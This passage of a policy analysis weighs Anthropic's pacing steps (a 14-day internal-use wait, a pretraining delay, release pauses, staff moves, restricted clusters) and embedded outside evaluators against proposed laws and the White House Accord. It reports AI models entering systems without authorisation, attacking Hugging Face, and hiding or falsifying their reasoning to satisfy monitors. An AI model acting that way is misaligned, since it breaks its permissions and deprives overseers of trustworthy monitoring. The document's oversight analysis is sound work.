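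Lifland argues that nearly every pacing scheme needs this kind of accounting, including schemes that don't mention computing power. Dean and Larsen describe a log that could supply it. Whenever staff or their agents use a model internally, the log records which model ran, when, under whose access key, how much text it processed, and which research jobs it started. An auditor could find every job that used the held-back model in its first 14 days and check what each job was for.

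The exemption for safety and security work makes compliance slower to check. If the new model were forbidden to do anything, any appearance in the log would prove a breach. Under Anthropic's rule, the model will appear there from the first day for legitimate reasons, so someone has to read the jobs and judge their purpose. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are the natural people to do this. If a company had no such evaluators, outsiders would have to take its word.

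### How much time one wait gains

A simple case, which is not a forecast, illustrates why a 14-day wait does not delay the next model by 14 days.

Suppose that building the next model takes a fixed amount of research, which would last *W* days with the old model's help. The new model multiplies the speed of research by *s*. Without a waiting period, researchers use the new model from the start and finish in *W*/*s* days. With a wait of *L* days, they first do *L* days of research at the old speed. The remaining *W* − *L* days' worth then goes *s* times as fast, so the total is

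*L* + (*W* − *L*)/*s*.

Subtracting *W*/*s* gives the delay:

*L* − *L*/*s* = *L*(1 − 1/*s*).

The delay doesn't depend on the size of the project, as long as the project is too big to finish during the wait. If the new model doubles the speed of research, *s* is 2 and the delay is half the wait, or 7 days for a 14-day wait and 30 days for a 60-day wait. For example, a project that would take 180 days at the old speed takes 90 days without a wait. With a 60-day wait, 120 days of work remain when the wait ends, and these take 60 days at the new speed. The project then takes 120 days in total, which is 30 days longer.

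| How much the new model speeds up research | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

A doubling is probably too high a value of *s* for today's models. METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic covers the gains from several new models, whereas *s* is the gain from one model over the previous one.

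AI's contribution may also be smaller than METR thinks. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more computing power for experiments. After allowing for that extra computing power, Tadepalli credits AI with less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's guess of 80%. The post uses a formula from Greenblatt that resembles Cotra's but gives labour slightly more weight than computing power, with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45. Under that formula, even a model that doubled the productivity of labour would speed up research only about 1.5 times if computing power stayed the same. So the upper rows of the table are the realistic ones for now, and Anthropic's 14 days probably set it back by less than a week per model.

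The bottom row is closer to what Amodei fears, a new model that makes research ten times as fast. The 180-day project would then take 18 days without a waiting period, about 31 days with a 14-day wait, and 72 days with a 60-day wait. However fast the new model is, the next one cannot arrive before the wait ends unless the old model could have finished the project by then. The wait resembles a control rod because it has little effect while AI adds little to research and slows progress most when AI adds a great deal. A company that doubts recursive self-improvement is near therefore has little reason to object to the rule.

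The table does not show the head start for safety work. Suppose the new model doubles the speed of safety research as well. During a 60-day wait, safety researchers would do work that used to take them 120 days, while capability researchers would do only 60 days' worth. Even if the wait caused little delay, it would shift the balance toward safety research.

A company that waits alone, though, gains time for safety work but falls behind its competitors. At a doubling per model, a 60-day wait would put Anthropic a month further behind an unrestrained rival with every generation. A law that applied to all American companies would remove most of that disadvantage, which is a fair reason for proposing 60 days to Congress while adopting 14. Still, Anthropic might have been able to adopt 20 or 30.

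### Estimates for the whole takeoff

In practice the wait would apply to one model after another, and the delays would add up. The AI Futures Project's computer model of the takeoff accounts for this. Lifland used it to estimate how much a waiting period would delay two milestones. One is full automation of AI research, which he dates from the arrival of an AI that does this research as well as the top human researchers. The other is AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock used the same computer model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability.

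| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide distributions, and he stresses their uncertainty. For the longer wait, he assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, an assumption he calls generous. A law triggered only by "significantly greater capabilities" would gain less, because it would leave a loophole for small upgrades. The 14-day figures assume that the wait stays in force throughout the takeoff. They also matter less for the world as a whole if only Anthropic waits, because another company might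 reach the milestones first.

The delay to white-collar automation is longer than the wait itself. In the simple case above, a single wait can never cause a delay longer than itself, so a delay of 3.5 months or more has to come from several waits in succession. Each wait makes the next model late, and that model then has to go through its own wait before it can speed anything up. This also helps explain why later milestones are delayed more.

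The estimates by Lifland and by Gould and Bostock agree fairly well, but they come from the same computer model, so their agreement does little to confirm them. Anyone who thinks the AI Futures Project is wrong about how fast a takeoff would be should doubt both.

Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician who wants the companies to stop altogether, calculated the total wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposed that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer halt it. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, less than three months. He had compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After reading Part 2, he thought 85 was a more accurate figure than 50.

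To get his total, he assumes that no progress happens during a wait and that no unused progress builds up for later. In the formula, this means setting *s* to infinity, so that the old model contributes nothing. With *s* at 2, six waits would gain 42 days. Häggström knows that he is being generous, and says that six generations may also be a gross overestimate. His figure is more than twice the 37 days that Gould and Bostock got for the same wait, so the rule looks even weaker on their numbers than on those of its harshest critic.

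Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's pacing proposals in their current form would not achieve his September goal of an "extra year or two", and on these figures they are right. A 60-day wait gains about a third of a year, or roughly two days for each day of waiting. At that rate, gaining a whole year would take a wait of about six months. In their results, the 14-day wait gains more per day than the 60-day one, so the wait needed may be even longer, which makes August's nine months look less extreme. By comparison, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would gain about a year.

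The most important part of the legal proposal may therefore be the provision that lets an agency lengthen the wait substantially. Lifland considers a wait of 60 to 90 days a good first step and recommends making it longer. He also thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is worth having, partly as practice. Anthropic will have to decide, project by project, what counts as capability research, and a record of those decisions would help Congress draft a definition.

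### Why six weeks of delay may gain three days

Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Lifland's median estimate is that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

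These judgements conflict less than they seem to. Amodei is talking about the date of one model, and six weeks is a long time for a company in a close race. Lifland is asking when AI will become dangerous, and Anthropic's researchers kept finding better algorithms and data while the training run waited. The run can use these improvements when it starts in January, so the model will be late but should be better than a November run would have produced.

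Lifland calls such a stock of unused improvements a "software overhang". It can cause a sudden jump in capability when training resumes, and a foreign government could steal it in the meantime. For a similar reason, annawang decided that companies should have to wait before using their latest checkpoint, but not before training the next one. A waiting period on use creates less of an overhang because it slows the research itself.

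The postponement also happens only once, while a waiting period repeats with every new model. Lifland therefore expects a 14-day wait, repeated throughout the takeoff, to gain more time than a single delay three times as long. That holds only if Anthropic keeps the rule, which it has so far adopted as an experiment.

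## Anthropic's delayed training run, paused releases and reassigned staff

Besides the 14-day wait and the embedded evaluators, Amodei listed five steps that Anthropic was taking on its own, which several news reports conflated. The steps included a pause in releases, a limit on the use of one model inside the company, and a six-week delay for a model that Anthropic has not begun to train. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) combined these into a single model that Anthropic would neither release nor let its employees use freely for another six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported the training delay under a headline about a release. Constantin's headline described the next model as slipping to January, but January is only the earliest month its training can start. *Anthropic delays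 next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) kept the steps separate.

| Step | What stops | What continues | What ends it | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | The main training run for the next model, until January at the earliest | Smaller-scale research and development | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress on safety and security | Staff and embedded evaluators |
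| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Sale of existing models; use of new ones inside the company | Better misuse classifiers | Anyone can see a launch; only insiders can see how good the classifiers are |
| Limited internal deployment | Full use of one frontier model by staff | Limited use, and testing | Stronger monitoring and controls | Staff and embedded evaluators |
| Staff moves | Capability work by dozens of people, with over 100 more to follow | Capability work by everyone else | No end date for the first group | Staff and embedded evaluators |
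| Security measures | Use of the most sensitive models outside restricted clusters | Training and research inside them | Nothing; these are lasting changes | Security auditors, if Anthropic admits them |

### Pretraining moves to January

Amodei writes that Anthropic wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" before training its next generation of models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company therefore moved the start of pretraining from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it will postpone the run again if necessary.

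According to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), Anthropic is meanwhile fixing vulnerabilities, setting up restricted computing clusters and replacing outside software with its own. It is also cleaning its pretraining data and the environments it uses for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It makes sense to do this work before training. A thief could copy a model's weights from the first day of the run, so the defences need to be ready by then, and the training data has to be clean before the model learns from it. The reinforcement learning environments are a weaker reason to delay pretraining. An environment that rewards the wrong thing can teach a model to cheat, but the model normally doesn't use those environments until later.

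Amodei says that no safety or security incident prompted the delay, nor any credible concern that one had occurred. But Anthropic was already trying to improve its security and alignment because of incidents that summer. On 31 August its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described changes made after three cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems without authorisation. They could do so because an outside company's misconfigured test environment left them connected to the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute had reported a further case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

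Amodei argues that six weeks is a long time because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up almost half of that lead. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month American lead over Chinese models. The delay is therefore a bigger risk to Anthropic's position among American companies than to the American lead over China, which Amodei is determined to keep.

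In a footnote that Slashdot quotes, Amodei adds that the smaller-scale research will "make up some (but far from all) of the delay". Lifland's estimate of two or three days implies that this research makes up for nearly all of the delay.

### The release pause and Claude Fable 5.2

Amodei writes, in a passage that Johnson quotes, that Anthropic "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" because its misuse classifiers were not good enough. He adds that this delayed some launches. Yet Anthropic had made a new frontier model, Claude Fable 5.2, generally available on 9 November, three weeks before the essay.

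Anthropic did not withdraw Fable 5.2. Rojas found it still listed as available on 1 December, along with its sibling Mythos 5.2 and the older models. The most likely explanation is that the pause applies to models stronger than those already on sale, since Amodei says the classifiers fell short of the standard that "more capable models require". Anthropic presumably considered its classifiers good enough for Fable 5.2 but not for its next models.

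Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic was already matching access to safeguards, and the pause extends that practice to models for which it doesn't yet have adequate safeguards.

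Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). An Anthropic mathematician used one of them, a research version of Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Amodei does not name the models he is holding back, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the research version is one of them. It is also unclear whether a modest upgrade to Fable would count as a "new frontier model".

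The pause protects people from what customers might do with a model, but does much less about what the model might do by itself inside the company. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were also unreleased models.

Limited internal deployment addresses that second danger. Amodei writes that Anthropic "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model" and restricted its use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. He uses the past tense, so the restriction may already be over. If so, Anthropic could be using a model freely for its own research while judging it too dangerous to sell, and the public would know less and less about the most capable systems. Mills reports that people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal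 use only.

### Moving staff to safety work

In recent months Anthropic indefinitely moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. They came mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models). Nolan reports that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are now moving too.

Reassigning staff may slow Anthropic down more than the training delay does. Suppose a fifth of Anthropic's capability researchers moved (an invented figure). By the square-root rule in Cotra's model, algorithmic progress would run at about 89% of its old pace. If algorithms account for half of total progress, total progress would run at about 95%. Anthropic would lose nearly three weeks of progress a year for as long as those teams stayed smaller, whereas the training delay happens only once.

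The real loss could be larger, because senior people tend to contribute more than others. It could also be much smaller if the share is lower or if AI agents take over some of the work. Anthropic also has the money to hire replacements. It raised $81 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, the largest initial public offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report. To judge whether the move slowed anything, an evaluator should therefore look at the size of the capability teams a year from now, as well as how many people left them.

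The reassigned staff also add to safety work, whether or not Anthropic slows down. Engineers who built the training systems know where those systems are weak, so they should be useful on security and monitoring right away. They may take longer to learn alignment research.

### Restricted clusters and 18,000 flaws

Anthropic now keeps its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters, where fewer people and programs can reach the weights. This is its most direct measure against theft, and it matters more as the gap grows between the company's internal models and those it sells. It also limits the damage if a model misbehaves, since a model there should have fewer routes to other systems.

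The company also says that it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, using its own models to find many of them. The number reflects a lot of effort, but it is weak evidence of how safe the weights are now, because some of the issues may have been trivial and a thief needs only one serious undiscovered flaw. A total this high also suggests that the systems were less secure before the search than a company guarding frontier models would want.

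EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) distinguishes this figure from the number of vulnerabilities Anthropic has found in other people's software. Its disclosure programme has identified 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, and maintainers have confirmed patches for 629 of them, or about 12%. Anthropic can order its own engineers to fix a flaw, but it has to wait for the volunteers and other companies that maintain these projects. From January, it plans to give maintainers 30 days to deal with serious flaws before the technical details become public.

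Tighter security protects Anthropic's revenue as well as everyone else's safety, so the company has good commercial reasons to pursue it anyway. That makes the security measures the least surprising of the five steps, and probably the most durable.

### How binding the steps are

Parekh writes that Amodei calls all the voluntary steps experiments. In the quoted passages, Amodei uses "experiment" for the 14-day wait and describes the steps as a whole as "first steps" that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time". The difference is small in practice, since Anthropic could change its mind under either description.

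Most of the commitments would also be hard to break, because Anthropic decides for itself when their conditions are met. The training delay ends when the company is content with its progress, and the release pause ends when it thinks its classifiers are good enough. If it launched a much stronger model in February and said the classifiers had improved, outsiders could test whether the model gives dangerous answers, but without a published standard they could not show that Anthropic had broken its word. The clearest commitment is not to begin pretraining the next model before January. Starting earlier would be a plain breach, and staff or an embedded evaluator could notice it.

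Commenters on StanislavKrym's post doubt that Anthropic would fake the delay. Jacob Young expects that someone inside would blow the whistle. Afterimage thinks that by cheating now the company would lose its reputation for a very small gain, but makes an exception for the last few months before superintelligence, when the gain would be much larger. That exception is serious because a slowdown would matter most in those months.

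The share listing adds a limited legal check. Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about something important, and the start date of its next model probably qualifies. But this only protects against false statements, so if Anthropic announced in January that it had changed its policy, investors would have no grounds to sue.

The proposed US law would close this gap because Anthropic would no longer be the only judge of its own readiness. Until then, Anthropic could make the steps firmer by publishing the standards for its classifiers and weight security before it knows whether they will meet them.

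### Pressure from staff, critics and protesters

Anthropic announced these steps after a difficult month. METR's finding that the pace had doubled led to awkward coverage on 5 November, such as ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, then said in a published statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. A few days later, on the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside the company's San Francisco headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, spoke there. Nolan adds that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months, and that some of them think it has pushed the whole industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

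On 24 November Mills reported in Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The sources said these models were difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some models had hidden their reasoning or written out a false version to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profit before safety.

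Because the sources are anonymous and the report covers two companies, it is hard to tell which claims apply to Anthropic. Anthropic's spokesperson mentioned a pretraining delay for security in the report, six days before Amodei's essay. If this was the same delay as the one in the essay, as seems likely, the company had decided on it before the report appeared. The worries that Mills describes may still have contributed to the decision, since employees could raise them without going to a reporter.

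OpenAI was moving in a similar direction. Its spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic loses less by delaying if a rival is delayed as well.

### What the steps cost

Amodei calls the delays to release and internal deployment "costly". *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October he defended Anthropic by saying it had held back its Mythos model for four months for safety and had turned away firms under Chinese control. Those decisions presumably also cost it sales. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts only part of this defense. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a real short-term cost, sometimes does not, and at other times has little choice.

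The release pause could belong to that last group. If a model can help people carry out cyberattacks and the classifiers can't reliably stop it, releasing it would be dangerous for Anthropic as well as the public, so a cautious company might pause the release even if it had no interest in pacing. The pause still costs Anthropic money because it can't sell its stronger product, and Rojas notes that OpenAI and Google have kept up frequent updates.

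RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, argues that the steps together are a substantial sacrifice, especially the staff moves. But he also suggests that the companies would lose less by slowing down now than they would have before. They have made it harder for Chinese developers to train on their models' answers, and he thinks OpenAI's own safety problems this autumn have delayed it about as much as Anthropic. If he is right, Anthropic gives up less of its position than the six weeks suggest.

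Archimedes, on the same page, asks whether the training delay is real. A developer that has just finished one pretraining run often needs its chips for the later stages of training that model. If Anthropic had already planned to use its chips that way until January, it could present an ordinary gap in the schedule as a sacrifice. Nothing published so far rules this out. An embedded evaluator could settle the question by checking the training schedule from before the decision and how Anthropic used its chips in December.

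Anthropic's shares had been offered at $83 and had dipped below that in the week before the essay, according to a Reuters report that Parekh cites. On 30 November they rose about 7% at the opening and closed at $106.45, up 15.9% on the day, ABC News reports. The rise suggests that investors did not expect the steps to do lasting damage to the business.

One day of trading is limited evidence. The shares had already recovered to about $92 before that Monday. Over the weekend, rumours had also spread that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI. The company has not confirmed them and some experts think them overblown, but they could have attracted buyers whatever the essay said. Some investors may also have decided that a stolen or misbehaving model would cost them more than a late one. Still, the rise makes it harder to argue that investors would punish Anthropic for going a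 little slower, for instance by waiting longer than 14 days.

Häggström and Lifland would probably not be impressed even if every step hurt Anthropic. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small, and a measure can hurt a company in a close race while doing little to prepare the world for superintelligence. The staff moves have the best chance of both hurting Anthropic's position and helping the world prepare, if Anthropic leaves the old posts empty.

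## Outside evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can see when Anthropic releases a model, but not when it starts a training run or what its researchers do with an unreleased model. Embedded evaluators could see these things, and they are the one measure that appears in both essays. Amodei promised them in September, Anthropic let the first ones in that autumn, and in November he proposed that the law require them at every frontier company.

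### Why a slowdown needs inspectors

A company that slows down risks falling behind rivals that only pretend to. If OpenAI announced a 14-day wait like Anthropic's and nobody could check it, Anthropic would have to consider that OpenAI might be cheating, and OpenAI would have the same worry about Anthropic. Evaluators inside both companies would let each slow down without having to trust the other. Amodei therefore calls embedded evaluators "the key step for *verifiability*" of any pacing commitment. He also includes them in his account of pacing, in which companies take adequate time to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirm that they have.

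By this logic, evaluators at Anthropic mainly reassure everyone else. Anthropic learns nothing about OpenAI or Google from them, so it has its own reason to want governments to require the same of its rivals.

Amodei's September outline listed the evaluators' jobs but did not settle who should receive their reports. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) described the work more fully. Evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and use them, and talk directly to employees. An ordinary outside tester questions a finished model and cannot learn that way whether researchers used it before a 14-day wait ended.

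Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, thinks it is too early to talk about verification. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, so outside investigators should first produce more evidence. This is a strong objection to checking a claim such as "the risk is low", but a weaker one to checking pacing commitments, because "no capability research with this model for 14 days" is specific enough for an inspector to find a breach.

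### Six people from METR

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the team's six members have company computers, desks, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to speak to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks.

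Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and information about the architecture, or internal design, of its models. Its reason is that evaluators also work with other companies, and that leaking architecture details would be damaging, while those details seldom matter to a risk assessment. They could sometimes matter, for instance if a new design let a model reason without putting its reasoning into words. Anthropic says it will share such details when they are highly relevant, but it decides when they are. The six also work under an enforceable contract that separates them from the rest of METR.

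Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. In the first, Anthropic chooses what evaluators see, and they need its approval to publish anything. In the second, they see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand. Evaluators in the third tier have the same publication rights as those in the second and also get employee-like access. METR is the only organisation in the third tier so far.

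Anthropic also works with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, a biosecurity research group that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July. For SecureBio's earlier review of the February risk report, Anthropic supplied the unredacted report and another 110 pages, then answered more than 70 questions over two months.

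Such access has already changed what the public knows. On 20 October METR published a review of the misalignment part of Anthropic's August report. As 春夏冬 recounts, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. After reading the unredacted report's examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring system had responded, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably detect a high risk.

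The private version of the August report also contained more doubt about the pace of research than the public one. Brinsa quotes a sentence from it: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Outside evaluators would not have learned this from testing a released model.

### Auditors under the White House Accord

Anthropic's rivals made a related promise on 29 September, when President Trump and six technology executives signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang of Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

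They agreed that a company training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, during training as well as deployment, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
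4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

The Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." These terms help explain how Huang, who had said two weeks earlier that the industry needed no new laws, could sign beside Amodei.

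The companies also promised to meet regularly to work out common safety standards, Mascellino reports. Awkwardly, they pledged to have outsiders assess their controls before they had agreed on what adequate controls are.

The Accord overlaps with Amodei's plan, and Anthropic could presumably count METR as its external evaluator. But a company could also satisfy the Accord with an auditor who visits once a year, reads the control documents and reports to the board. The table compares both arrangements with the bank examiners Amodei cites as his precedent.

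| | Bank examiner | External auditor under the Accord | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Law | Voluntary pledge | Voluntary contract |
| Main task | Assess the bank's risks and its compliance with the rules | Assess whether internal controls work | Assess risks, incidents and safeguards from inside |
| Who receives the findings | The supervising agency, mostly in confidence | An independent committee of the board | The public, after any redactions |
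| Power over the company | The agency can order changes | None of its own | None, apart from publicity |

The Accord provides some of the inspectors that pacing needs, but none of its four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. An auditor could find every control in working order at a company that was improving its models as fast as it could.

### A legal duty for every frontier company

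Amodei's November proposal would replace the pledge with a law. In the passage Lifland quotes, it would require all frontier companies to give embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access". The evaluators would judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate and whether they "operate as described". The adequacy test is more demanding, since a company can follow a poor safety plan exactly. The AI Futures Project supports the requirement, though it disagrees with Amodei about much else.

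A statute would also deal with the hardest criticism of the present arrangement, which came four days after the September essay. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. Bank supervisors work for the government and a bank cannot send them away, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR's staff know that they could lose their access if they made themselves unwelcome.

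The October terms reduce this problem without removing it. Suppose METR's team found a new model doing capability research on the fifth day of its 14-day wait. The team could not switch it off, but it could publish the breach, and Anthropic could not veto the report. Anthropic could require METR to redact what the model had been working on if that fell into an agreed category, but METR could then say publicly whether it thought the redaction was justified. If Anthropic cut off METR's access, METR would be free to say so. Such publicity is a real deterrent for a company that sells itself on safety, but it would do much less to deter a company with less reputation to lose, which is a good argument for a law. Amodei's proposed law would give the power to block a model to the government, not to the evaluators.

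### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic said in October that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture fits this description poorly. Anthropic pays it directly, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture earns tens of billions of dollars a year, so it hardly needs the fee. But it would itself be worse off if its findings led Anthropic to withdraw or restrict a model its staff use.

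Anthropic acknowledges the problem and would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or government. It says it pays Accenture because neither source exists yet. It aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

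METR is further removed from the companies. It is funded mainly by donations, has taken no money from AI companies, and refuses gifts made by frontier companies' employees or at their direction. It does accept large numbers of free tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill for their models. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used them mostly for data analysis in its autumn assessment of Anthropic. Gyges objects that tokens are worth money, and that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR all along but admits having no proof.

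The social ties are harder to dismiss because METR itself has disclosed them. Some of its staff are close to employees of AI companies, and METR shared a research centre with some of them when Gyges wrote. METR's conflict-of-interest policy is to reduce such conflicts where it can and report the rest.

METR's published work is better evidence of its independence than the policy is. In May it wrote of Anthropic's February risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." A captured evaluator would be unlikely to write that, or to criticize the monitoring as METR did in October. Still, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks it reviewed in the August report were low, and nobody has yet seen what happens when METR concludes that Anthropic must stop something profitable.

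Financial auditors also take fees from the companies they audit, but they must follow legal rules on independence, and regulators inspect their work. AI evaluators have no such system. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this kind of gap in the Accord a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the AI auditors. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so it would gain if accreditation became compulsory, but the question is still a good one.

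### Who decides what the public reads

Under the October terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it makes the final decision on whether a passage belongs to a category it may redact. Cotra argues that outsiders should be able to read an evaluator's evidence and form their own view, partly so that they can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's research fell well short of that standard because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

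That report may not be a fair test of the new terms. METR states that for this assessment Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which sounds broader than a short list of categories. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it had found that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways, so readers have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty. The October review shows how much the subject matters. Anthropic had a veto and full redaction rights over that review and used neither. The company seems readier to let outsiders criticise its safeguards than to let them describe how it makes its models better, which is the information pacing depends on.

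Elected officials have not been given the redacted material either. Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December and refused to provide the full report or the missing information. White (2026) accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Anthropic says the details could speed up other developers. That justifies not publishing them, but it is a weaker reason for refusing a confidential reading, which White did not offer. In bank supervision, by contrast, the state reads the examiners' findings even though the public seldom does.

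### Too few qualified people

METR has about 35 employees, according to a figure Gyges cites, while Anthropic has thousands. Placing six evaluators at each of the Accord's six signatories would take 36 people, more than METR's entire staff.

A team of six cannot watch everything that thousands of employees and their AI agents do, but Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR could not even record what Anthropic is doing. The autumn assessment took roughly half a year of one person's work and produced the best public estimate of how fast Anthropic is moving. A small team can answer a narrow question like that one, and whether a company started a training run before January is an even narrower question.

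METR has already done a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But a study that lasts a few weeks needs far fewer people than keeping evaluators at each company permanently.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up the field, or about $400 million a year between them. Expertise may be harder to secure than money. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, told a conference in October that evaluators need expertise suited to the system they are testing, EconoTimes reports. An agent consists of a model and the software around it, known as a harness, and a good harness can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An evaluator who tests only the model can therefore underestimate what the company has built. Solaiman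 added that evaluators' methods are too inconsistent for anyone to compare their results easily. Until evaluators agree on common methods, Congress could require them in every frontier company and still be unable to tell which company was the most careful.

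## Mandatory testing, the power to block models, and state law

The first two of Amodei's five principles for US law would let the government stop a company from using a dangerous model, a power that embedded evaluators lack. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks before selling it outside the company, and the model would have to pass mandatory tests.

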